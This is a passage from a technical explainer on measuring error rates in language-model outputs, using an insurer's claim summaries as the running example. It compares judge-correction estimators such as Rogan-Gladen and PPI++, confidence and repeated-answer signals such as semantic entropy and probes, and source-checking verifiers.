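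A low J makes the Rogan-Gladen estimate unstable because the formula divides every sampling error by J. PPI++ is more stable because λ approaches zero as J does, so the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone.

J alone doesn't show how useful a judge is when errors are rare. Suppose 8% of summaries are wrong and three judges each have a J of 0.65. The table shows how much 400 human labels are worth when PPI++ combines them with 10,000 judge labels.

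| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0% | about 1,020 |
| 70% | 5% | about 590 |
| 100% | 35% | about 460 |

False alarms distort the estimated error rate more than missed errors do, because there are 11 or 12 correct summaries for every wrong one. An insurer using a judge to estimate the error rate should therefore tune it to raise few false alarms, even if it misses more errors. This may be the wrong setting for a verifier, because any error it misses goes straight into use.

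Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan-Gladen with unlimited judge labels is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, Rogan-Gladen is never more precise unless that accuracy is above about 85%. By their formula, the judge would need to be about 94% accurate when the error rate is 8%, and about 98% accurate when it is 2%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, was good enough, although the stronger ones came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task for the judge.

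### The case for Rogan-Gladen

Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend Rogan-Gladen. They combine it with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the flag rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The variance is approximately

[F(1 − F) / n + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ + θ² × c(1 − c) / m₁] / J²

where *F* is the flag rate, θ the estimated error rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *c* the catch rate. People have labelled *m₀* correct and *m₁* wrong outputs. To make the interval reliable in small samples, the method adds a few imaginary observations to each count. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 accuracy levels, with 1,000 judge labels and 200 human ones, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

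For the insurer, the interval runs from 3.5% to 11.7%. The Wilson interval from the 400 human labels alone was 5.7% to 11.1%, so using the judge made the estimate less precise. About 72% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, 23% from uncertainty about the catch rate, and only 5% from the 10,000 judge labels.

Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the human labels between correct and wrong outputs. For a fairly accurate judge, the best ratio of wrong to correct outputs is roughly

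F / (1 − F) × √(share of errors missed / false-alarm rate)

For the insurer, this means about 86 wrong summaries and 314 correct ones, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. An equal split would give 2.4 points. A simple random sample, with 32 wrong and 368 correct, also gives about 2.0, so the insurer would gain almost nothing over random sampling. The insurer would also struggle to collect 86 wrong summaries without distorting the catch rate. If the extra ones came from complaints, for example, their errors might be more obvious than usual, which would make the judge look better than it is.

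The paper's main argument for Rogan-Gladen is that it can use human labels from a different period or dataset. It assumes only that the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same in both places, while the error rate may differ. In the paper's simulation, accuracy stayed at 50% on the judged answers and ranged from 25% to 75% on the human-labelled ones. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, but PPI did not.

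### The case for PPI++

Chen and colleagues compare the methods' precision when the human-labeled outputs are drawn at random from those under evaluation. They prove that in large samples, for any imperfect judge that is better than chance, plain PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen, and PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest of the three. In their simulations of 2,000 outputs, with 20 to 200 human labels, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When the judge was right 60% of the time on both correct and wrong outputs, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

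They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three model pairs from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as the labelled sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate had an average width of 27 to 30 points for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be useful. The 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so even PPI++ gained nothing from these judges, whose J was only 0.14 to 0.46.

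The disagreement is mostly about where the labels come from. The next table compares the methods when the insurer reuses its 400 labels in a later month. It assumes an original catch rate of exactly 70% and an original false-alarm rate of exactly 5%, ignores sampling error, and uses a PPI++ weight of 0.50, the best value for the original month.

| Change since labelling | True error rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
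|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Error rate falls to 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| False-alarm rate rises to 10% | 8% | 15.1% | 12.6% | 10.3% |

Rogan-Gladen is correct in the second row because the judge has not changed. PPI++ is furthest off there because it gives the most weight to the old labels. The order is reversed in the third row because Rogan-Gladen counts every extra false alarm as a sign of more errors and then divides by J. Setting λ to 1/J would make PPI++ correct in the second row, but Fiedler shows that this makes PPI++ the same as Rogan-Gladen.

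An insurer that can label a fresh random sample of the outputs it wants to measure should use PPI++. The assumptions about what stays constant then don't matter, because the sample and the judged outputs come from the same distribution. Rogan-Gladen is a reasonable stopgap when new labels aren't available and there is good reason to think the judge behaves as before. A new model, a new prompt or a different mix of claims can change how often the judge errs.

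### Comparing two models with one set of labels

When comparing models with Rogan-Gladen, the insurer could make the worse model look better if it measures the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate on one model's outputs and reuses them for every other model. Reusing the rates saves work, but the comparison can be wrong if the judge treats the models differently.

Suppose the insurer's current model has an error rate of 8%, and the judge has its usual 70% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate. A new model makes errors in only 6% of summaries, but its writing style raises the judge's false-alarm rate to 10%. The judge flags 10.2% of the current model's summaries and 13.6% of the new one's. Correcting these figures with the judge's usual catch rate and false-alarm rate gives error rates of 8.0% and 13.2%, so the new model appears 5.2 points worse when it is actually 2 points better.

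When the same human-labelled data is used to measure the judge for both models, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by J. The correction therefore makes the apparent gap larger, even when the raw comparison points in the wrong direction, and can't reverse it.

Fiedler found this with real data, comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions in many subjects. The judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table gives the estimates of this difference (Gemma 3 minus Qwen) with 95% intervals.

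| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge count | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

With shared calibration, the Rogan-Gladen estimate favored the wrong model with high confidence, because J differed between the two models' answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, with an interval that included zero. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the values were 0.53 and 0.18. Shared calibration divided Mistral Large's raw difference of −12.7 points by 0.38, which gave about −33.

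PPI++ identified the right model, but its estimates were about 9 or 10 points too high, and the interval for Mistral Large excluded the true difference. With twice as many human labels, the intervals were narrower and both excluded the true difference. PPI++ relies mainly on the human-labelled questions when J is low, so its estimates may have been too high because those questions happened to favour Gemma 3. Whatever the cause, a low J is a reason to doubt every estimate in the table.

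Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with an interval, before sharing calibration data. On the biology questions, that interval excluded zero by a wide margin for both judges. But an interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing. On the mathematics questions, the interval included zero for both judges, and the models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Yet Rogan-Gladen estimates with shared calibration put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both of those intervals excluded zero. Checking J for each model also requires human labels for each model, which removes much of the reduction in labeling that sharing provides.

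### Limiting how bad the judge can be

With very few human labels, an estimate of the judge's catch rate may be implausibly high or low. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together, choosing the values that best fit the human and judge labels. The method restricts the catch rate and the false-alarm rate to ranges calculated from the human labels. By default these are 75% credible intervals, which have a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. For the insurer's 400 labels, the ranges would be about 58% to 77% for the catch rate and 4% to 7% for the false-alarm rate.

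The limits reduce the variance but add bias if the true value lies outside them. When errors are rare, a one-point mistake about the false-alarm rate causes far more bias than a one-point mistake about the catch rate, because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. At an 8% error rate, it causes about 11.5 times as much (92/8).

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar estimators. A version that applied the limits separately to groups of outputs with similar judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. They apply to the average accuracy of a single estimate, and the theory doesn't cover limits calculated from the same labels as the estimate. PPI++ is a safer choice for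 an insurer that has to state a margin of error.

### Choosing which outputs people label

Active labelling uses the judge's output to decide which summaries people should check. The simplest way is to label a larger share of the flagged ones. In the example, 42 of the 400 labelled summaries were flagged. If people instead labelled about 100 flagged and 300 unflagged summaries and weighted the results by group size, the standard error would fall from 1.13 to about 1.0 points, matching the precision of about 740 random labels. With 300 flagged and 100 unflagged summaries, the standard error would rise to 1.5 points, worse than using no judge, because the unflagged group makes up 90% of all outputs.

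More elaborate methods give each output a higher probability of being labelled when the model's prediction seems less certain. To avoid bias, they divide each correction by that probability. If people label an output that had a 1% chance of selection, its correction therefore counts 100 times, so a confident mistake can distort the whole estimate. To limit this risk, the usual method mixes the uncertainty-based probability with a fixed rate.

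Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, varied the mixture and found that relying almost entirely on the fixed rate tended to give the narrowest intervals. The fixed rate alone gave intervals about as narrow as an equal mixture did, and sometimes slightly narrower. They also proved that if the labelling probability can't depend on the current output, a standard learning rule settles on the highest fixed rate the budget allows. The proof doesn't rule out a benefit from looking at the current output, but their experiments showed no clear one. The data were survey answers, politeness scores, wine ratings and one synthetic set, so a judge of language-model errors might give different results.

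Choosing which outputs to label and correcting the estimate also have overlapping benefits. Stratified PPI divides the outputs into groups and applies PPI++ with a separate weight in each, as the GLIDE software library does. Liu and colleagues measured how much this correction adds when people have already sampled proportionally from groups with similar judge scores. With ten groups, even the best possible fixed weights, calculated from the complete human data, reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Without grouping by score, a fitted correction reduced it by 5% to 38% on the preference data. The sampling had therefore already used most of the judge's information.

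Unequal sampling had larger effects in both directions. Liu and colleagues allocated labels according to the uncertainty implied by the automatic scores, without first collecting a batch of human labels. Compared with proportional sampling, this lowered the mean squared error for 13 of 19 question-answering systems. Across all 19, the change ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top group were close to 1, but people accepted only 77% of its answers. The rule had cut that group's labels from 25 to five, out of 250. When they made the scores artificially more confident, the mean squared error rose in 26 of 27 tests.

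The choice of comparison can also make an active method look better than it is. Liu and colleagues adapted RobustASI, a method designed for unreliable uncertainty scores. Their version beat the same method with uniform sampling on 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat proportional sampling within score groups on only four. The insurer should therefore depart from proportional sampling only once it knows from earlier human labels how many errors the judge misses.

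## How well do a model's confidence and its repeated answers reveal its errors?

How well a model's confidence and repeated answers reveal its errors depends on the task. On some exam-style questions, a model's own estimate of how likely an answer is to be true separates right answers from wrong ones very reliably. On other tasks, the same signals do little better than chance, often because the model repeats the same wrong answer with high confidence. The insurer has to test the signals on claim summaries that people have labelled to find out how well they work there.

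### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the outputs it rates at 80% are correct. A reliability diagram shows this by grouping outputs with similar confidence and plotting each group's share of right outputs against its average confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those of an overconfident model lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal:

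ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose the insurer's model gives all 10,000 summaries a confidence score of 92%, and 92% of them are correct. The model is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0, but the insurer can't use the score to choose 3,000 summaries for review because every summary has the same one.

Routing outputs to reviewers depends on how well confidence ranks them, which AUROC measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right output has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless score, such as the constant 92%, and 1 for a perfect one. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes.

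A badly calibrated confidence score can still rank outputs perfectly. If the model stated 60% for every correct summary and 50% for every wrong one, its ECE would be 0.41, but a threshold of 55% would separate the correct summaries from the wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), can also favor a confidence score that ranks worse. Lower is better, but the Brier score is 0.07 for the constant 92% and 0.17 for the confidence score that ranks perfectly.

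With labelled outputs, an operator can correct poor calibration by replacing each confidence score with the observed share of correct outputs at that score. Poor ranking is harder to repair. Temperature scaling, a common correction, rescales all confidences by one formula without changing their order, so Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, found that it had no effect on selection. A buyer should therefore ask for the AUROC when a vendor calls a model "well calibrated". *Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score because weak predictors can have a low ECE. "Calibration" can also mean ranking, as it does in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026).

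The next table shows what different AUROCs would mean for the insurer if staff review the 30% of summaries with the lowest confidence and correct 80% of the wrong ones they see. It assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong summaries follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| AUROC | Catch rate | Accepted error rate | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
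| 0.6 | 42% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 0.9 | 87% | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The gate in the example workload catches 74% of errors, which requires a signal slightly better than 0.8. Many of the signals below are weaker than that.

### What each signal needs

| Signal | How it works | Access needed | Extra cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Averages the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote | Token probabilities | None |
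| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a percentage | Text only | A few words |
| P(True) | Asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of "True" | Token probabilities | One short call |
| Probe | Applies a small classifier to the model's internal activations | Model weights and labelled examples | Almost none after training |
| Self-consistency | Measures how many repeated answers match the most common one | Text only | Several more answers |
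| SelfCheckGPT | Checks each sentence against repeated answers | Text only | Several more answers and many comparisons |
| Semantic entropy | Measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings | Text only, or token probabilities in one version | Several more answers and comparisons |

A token is a word or part of a word, and many commercial services return the probability of each token along with the text. Averaging these probabilities works better for finding errors in short answers than in long ones. Suppose a summary has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98. If the probability of one token, the year of the accident, were 0.40 instead, the geometric average would drop only from 0.980 to 0.976. The insurer would learn more from the lowest probabilities among the dates and amounts.

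Any model can be asked to state its confidence, and Chatrath and colleagues used this method for their 16 clinical agents. Probes require the model's weights, so they can't be used with most commercial models unless the provider offers the score.

Methods that use repeated answers are the most expensive. Ten extra answers for each of the insurer's 10,000 summaries means 100,000 more model calls a month, and checking every pair in a set of ten takes 45 comparisons. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, suits long outputs because it scores sentences separately. A sentence stating that the policy had lapsed gets a poor score if most of the other versions contradict or omit it.

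### Semantic entropy step by step

Suppose the insurer wants to check the date of an accident. It asks the model for the date ten times, at a temperature (the setting that controls randomness) high enough for the answers to vary. Seven answers give 3 March, two give 13 March and one gives 3 May. A second model groups the answers by meaning, so "3 March" and "the third of March" count as the same. The groups' shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is

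−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 nats, and ten answers that agree have an entropy of 0, whether they are right or wrong.

Self-consistency would score the same answers at 0.7, the share of the largest group. That score would stay at 0.7 if the other three answers agreed with each other, but semantic entropy would fall to 0.61. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes another version of semantic entropy that weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, instead of counting all answers equally.

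The grouping step can fail if the insurer compares whole summaries, because almost any difference in content puts two versions into separate groups. Most pairs of regenerated summaries from Epic's hospital tool differed in meaning, so the score would be high for many good summaries. Comparing individual facts avoids this problem.

Grouping can also be too coarse. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) grouped answers by embedding similarity, a numerical measure of how alike two texts are in meaning. One of their tests was reading handwritten cheques, where a single misread digit makes the answer wrong but hardly changes the similarity. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 for GPT-5.4 on the cheques, the same as a constant score. A measure that used the degree of similarity between the same answers, without grouping them, reached 0.774. The grouping had treated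 differing answers as the same, so an insurer should compare dates and amounts exactly.

A model's repeated answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. If a question asks how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, 6, 7, 12 and 15 can all be right, depending on the jurisdiction.

### Errors that repeat

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, measuring disagreement among its answers won't reveal the error. Suppose all ten answers mean the same thing for 80% of the insurer's correct summaries and for half of its wrong ones. Then 7,360 correct and 400 wrong summaries have an entropy of 0. Accepting them all gives an accepted error rate of 5.2%, and a stricter threshold can't reduce it because all 7,760 have the same score.

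In tests, models often repeat the same wrong answer. Ma and colleagues asked two open models, Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B, factual questions in Chinese and English. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.77 over all questions. But the results imply that when all the sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, Qwen3-8B was wrong about 44% of the time in Chinese and 25% in English. For ERNIE, the figures were 23% and 14%. Pawar and colleagues measured how often the sampled answers to a hallucinated query all fell into one group. The share ranged from 39% on ambiguous questions to 99% on financial summaries, although coarse grouping may explain some of these cases.

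Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions, each before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They called an answer confident if its average token probability was at least 0.95. About 4% of Mistral-7B's confident answers were wrong before that training, and about 25% were wrong after it. Accepting only the trained version's confident answers would still have reduced the error rate among accepted answers from 58% to about 25%, but only a quarter of its answers would have been accepted.

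The team then took 1,000 confident errors from Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and asked each question ten more times at a temperature of 0.7. The same wrong answer persisted in 68.4% of cases for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B, while the correct answer appeared in only about 7% and 6% of cases. At a temperature of 1.0, the same wrong answer persisted less often, in 44% and 50% of cases, but mostly because the models gave other wrong answers instead.

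Agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question barely distinguished confident errors from confident right answers. On 500 of each per model, its AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, where 0.5 is chance. The spread of probabilities over possible next tokens distinguished them better, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732 respectively.

The comparison leaves out all lower-confidence answers, where disagreement is more likely to be informative, so it doesn't show that agreement is useless overall. The figures also need some caution because the paper's tables conflict. One gives the untrained Mistral-7B 97 confident errors and another gives it 63. Agreement also has a near-perfect area under the precision-recall curve, which is impossible if its AUROC is close to 0.5. The finding that wrong answers persist is more credible because the other studies found it too.

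Questions that invite common misconceptions produce the same problem. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared signals on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 such questions, using four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 and P(True) 0.44 to 0.64, while probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. The test may exaggerate the gap because it paired right and wrong answers to the same question, and semantic entropy normally gives each question one score, so it can't distinguish between the two answers.

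Few tests of repeated answers cover recent commercial models. Pawar and colleagues' results for GPT-5.4 are the main exception, and they don't suggest that the problem has disappeared. Across seven datasets, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62.

### Where confidence works

P(True) can work very well on conventional questions. In Cho and colleagues' tests, Qwen2-7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. Scores from the model's internal activations were about as good, so a probe would have added little on these tasks.

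How well stated confidence identifies errors varies much more between models. The best result comes from a small medical test in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), where GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919, GPT-4.1-nano 0.873, GPT-4.1-mini 0.786 and GPT-5-nano 0.644. GPT-5 gave only six wrong answers in 108 trials, so its AUROC could easily be much lower in a larger test. GPT-4.1-mini was right more often than GPT-4.1-nano, but its confidence was a worse guide to its errors.

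*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables. Average stated confidence was 88.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and between 95% and 99% for the other four. Only Gemini's stated confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones substantially better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812, while its P(True) was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.507. The paper advises against using either signal to decide when a model should abstain in high-stakes work.

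Some evidence suggests that newer models' stated confidence is more informative. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports accuracy and Brier scores for a range of models. A model that always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence would have a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). If a model scores lower than that, its confidence is at least partly related to whether it is right.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score with constant confidence | Actual Brier score |
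|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.143 | 0.103 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.244 | 0.251 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.247 | 0.367 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same Brier score, but Opus improves more on the score it would get by stating the same confidence every time, so its confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better by stating 55% every time. Its confidence may still rank its answers usefully, because severe overconfidence alone can worsen the Brier score. Release date isn't a safe guide to how well a model's confidence reveals its errors, since Flash-Lite belongs to the same generation as the most accurate model in the table.

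Probes give the best results on misconceptions, but they often fail on a new task. Cho and colleagues gave their models ready-made right and wrong answers and trained a probe, which is a classifier, on the resulting activations. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, which is close to chance. For instruction-tuned models, training on several datasets together raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91. An organisation would therefore need labelled examples that resemble its own task, though perhaps not many. With GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, training on 25 labelled examples gave 90% of the AUROC achieved with the full data.

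Answers supplied to a model may be easier to classify as right or wrong than answers it writes itself. Huang and colleagues trained probes on confident answers, half of them wrong, that versions of Mistral-7B had written themselves, and the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.80 in the late layers. The activations therefore seem to contain information about confident errors that repeated answers don't reveal.

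### Combining token and meaning signals

Token probabilities and repeated answers miss different errors, so combining them can help. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY tested 13 methods on seven datasets with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, usually sampling ten answers per question. The table gives AUROCs for GPT-5.4. Graded similarity compares the meanings of the answers without sorting them into groups. TopK uses token probabilities from all the sampled answers. Stacked is a classifier the team trained on labelled outputs, using both token and meaning signals.

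| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | TopK | Stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.611 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 | 0.516 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 | 0.710 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 | 0.678 |
| Long questions on company filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.725 |
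| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 | 0.802 |

TopK normally adds a measure of how widely the model spreads probability over alternative tokens to a measure of how much its confidence varies between answers. OpenAI's service returned only the chosen token's probability for GPT-5.4, so here TopK measured only the variation between answers. With that measure alone, it scored 0.812 on cheques. TopK can still miss errors that the model repeats. When all the sampled answers had the same meaning, between 21% and 56% of the hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, had a lower TopK uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

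Some version of Stacked was best or joint best in 11 of the 26 pairs of model and dataset that the team could score, and its best version was within 0.05 of the top score in 20. Stacked is therefore a reasonable starting point for an organisation with labelled outputs. But the datasets were small, with at most 200 examples each and only 30 for the company filings, and on every dataset the top method's confidence interval overlapped with at least one other method's.

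Results also depend on the temperature setting. Raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered the average AUROC of the Stacked methods from 0.700 to 0.461 on ambiguous questions, but raised it from 0.634 to 0.706 on multi-step ones. The insurer therefore can't assume that settings from another test will suit its own files. The financial summaries are probably the dataset closest to its task. On these, the Stacked methods did barely better than chance for GPT-5.4, while graded similarity reached 0.750.

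### Training a model to rank its own errors

The signals so far take the model as it is. Luo and colleagues instead trained models to state higher confidence when they are right than when they are wrong. The usual training reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so confidence makes no difference. In Luo and colleagues' method, the reward depends on how an answer's confidence ranks within a pool of answers. If there are N answers and an answer has rank r, counting from the least confident, its weight is

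1/N + 1/(N − 1) + … + 1/(N − r + 1)

A right answer adds its weight to the score, and a wrong one subtracts it. In a pool of five answers, the weights from least to most confident are 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28, so the most confident error lowers the score about eleven times as much as the least confident one. The experiments used pools of 1,536 answers.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. The last two columns give accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest stated confidence.

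| Training reward | ECE, similar questions | Top 10%, similar questions | Top 10%, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.57 | 46.0% | 59.1% |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 52.6% |
| Correctness and calibration | 0.05 | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 66.0% | 62.0% |

Rewarding calibration produced by far the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but rewarding ranking produced better selection. To check that the better selection didn't come from higher accuracy, the researchers looked only at questions that all three trained models got right or all got wrong. On these questions, the model trained for ranking had an average stated confidence of 89% when right and 52% when wrong. The averages were 45% and 39% for the model trained for calibration, and 100% and 98% for the one trained only for correctness.

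On other subjects, the gain over the untrained model was only about three points. On medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%, the model trained for ranking accepted only 3.0% of 1,273 test questions, or about 38, and got 78.9% of those right. The 95% interval for that accuracy is roughly 64% to 89%, so the result doesn't establish that the model met the target.

This kind of training requires answers that a program can mark and access to the model's weights. An insurer using a commercial model can't do it, and claim summaries would be hard to mark, but model providers could. The results suggest that optimising for calibration alone isn't enough.

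### Testing a signal on one's own outputs

The insurer can test any of these signals on the 400 summaries already labelled by people. It records the signal for each summary and calculates the AUROC from the 32 wrong and 368 correct ones. If the AUROC is 0.80, the 95% interval is about 0.71 to 0.89, which rules out a useless signal but is too wide to tell a good one from a mediocre one. With 100 errors, which would take about 1,250 labelled summaries, the interval narrows to about 0.75 to 0.85.

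Two signals with the same AUROC can perform differently at the threshold the insurer uses, so the insurer should also measure the catch rate at that threshold. If staff review the 30% of summaries with the lowest confidence and these include 24 of the 32 errors, the catch rate is 75%, with an interval of 58% to 87%. If the model repeats the other eight errors when asked again, more sampling won't help catch them, and the insurer needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence, such as comparing each date and amount with the claim file.

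## What does a verifier add, and how are several checks combined?

A verifier is most useful when it compares an output with something the model did not produce, such as the claim file or a policy database. A second model can also catch errors, but language models tend to miss the same ones. Two checks that each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. They usually catch less because their misses overlap, and an organisation has to measure that overlap on its own outputs.

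### What each kind of verifier can detect

| Kind of verifier | What it compares the output with | Errors it can find | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | A format, a sum or a database record | Impossible dates, wrong totals, unknown policy numbers | A real value in the wrong place, or anything without a rule |
| Source check | The document behind the output | Invented or contradicted claims | Omissions, and errors in the document itself |
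| Execution | The result of running a program or a proof checker | Code that fails a test, invalid steps in a proof | Behaviour that no test covers, or a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Second model | Another model's judgement | Potentially any error | Errors that fool both models |

Fixed rules need little computing power and give the same result every time. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a typical set: exact matching of values to the source, fuzzy matching that tolerates small differences, and arithmetic checks between fields, combined into one score. Rules like these would catch an invented repair cost in one of the insurer's summaries. They could miss the error if the model reported a £500 excess as the cost of a hire car, because £500 does appear in the file.

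*Beyond fabrication* (2026) deals with that problem in papers written by AI research agents. Its checker looks for each reported number in the experiment's files, then compares the words around the number in the paper with those around it in the file. A failed match doesn't prove a number is wrong, so the study also measures how many unmatched numbers people could trace. An insurer should do the same before treating failed lookups as errors.

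Execution suits code and mathematics best, but it can help with parts of a summary. If the model lists the repair invoices, a short program can add them up and compare the total with the one in the summary. The program can't detect an invoice that the model left off the list.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

To check a summary against its source, a verifier splits the summary into statements that can be true or false on their own. For each statement, it retrieves the relevant passages from the claim file and checks whether they support it. The insurer can then send the summary to staff if any statement is unsupported.

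False alarms add up quickly under this rule. If a summary contains 20 statements and the verifier wrongly flags 1% of correct statements, independently of each other, it will flag 18% of fully correct summaries. For the insurer, that means about 1,700 unnecessary reviews a month.

The best checks treat different kinds of claim differently. *FinGround* (2026) sorts financial claims by type and recomputes calculated figures from their formulas. Its detector reached an F1 of 91.4%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision (the share of flagged claims that are wrong). The detector did better on claims about the attributes of companies and other entities (95.6%) than on numerical claims (88.1%). Without the sorting by type, the full system's hallucination rate on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, rose from 4.9% to 11.7%.

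A check's precision falls when errors are rare, as it does for human raters. A check that catches 60% of wrong outputs and flags 10% of correct ones has a precision of 79% when 39% of outputs are wrong. At the insurer's 8% error rate, its precision is only 34%. The insurer therefore can't learn much about its own review load from a vendor's precision or F1 figure unless the error rates are similar.

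*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a verifier with four ways of dividing and searching the guidelines. The verifier flagged 141 to 157 claims in each set-up, but an audit found that only 44.7% to 50.6% of the flagged claims were hallucinations. The rest were verifier mistakes, or reflected differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. The best set-up caught hallucinations in 47 of the 59 dataset rows that contained them. Dividing the guidelines into smaller pieces increased the number of hallucinations caught from 63 to 72 but also produced more verifier mistakes.

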